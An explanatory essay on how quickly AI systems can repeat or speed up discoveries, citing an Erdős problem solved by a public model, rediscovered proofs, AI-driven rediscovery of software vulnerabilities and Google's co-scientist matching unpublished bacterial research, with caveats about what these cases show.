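Once a public model can solve a problem from a simple request, the wait for a second solution depends mainly on when somebody else asks. Physics World reports that Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a problem posed by Erdős, and the model solved it after mathematicians had tried for 60 years without success. Anyone else with access to the model could have made the same request, so those 60 years are a poor guide to how long a second solution would have taken in 2026.

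New methods can spread just as quickly. Quanta Magazine reports that within days of one AI result, related techniques led to solutions of other important problems. This shows how quickly people can use a disclosed idea, but not how soon anyone would have found the technique without the AI result.

AI systems have also repeated work by people. When researchers ran one system on open Erdős problems, it solved two that had no known solution. It also correctly proved four others that the researchers later learned had already been solved in the literature. The system may have learned from those papers during training, so those four proofs may not be independent. Other groups later obtained three of the six results independently, which is better evidence that several searchers were close to the same results.

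Duplicate reports of software flaws could provide many more cases, but public counts don't include them. A flaw normally gets one CVE however many people report it, and companies that pay for reports usually reward only the first. In 2017, before AI tools could find flaws at scale, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of a stock of secret vulnerabilities within a year. If AI made every flaw ten times as likely to be found at any moment, that share would rise to 44%. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for 2026.

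The best-known repeat of a human discovery in biology involved Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents that proposes hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about ten years studying pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside the shells of viruses. They had found that the same pieces reach different species of bacteria by attaching themselves to the tails of different viruses, but had not yet published this. In a test made public in February 2025, they asked the co-scientist how the pieces reach different species, and two days later its top suggestion was the same mechanism.

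Comparing ten years with two days greatly exaggerates the co-scientist's search speed. The co-scientist didn't have the unpublished answer, but it had a 2023 paper in which the team had already shown that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, so only the last step was missing. The ten years also included the experiments that proved the mechanism, which the co-scientist didn't do. The team had also chosen the question and already knew that the question had an answer.
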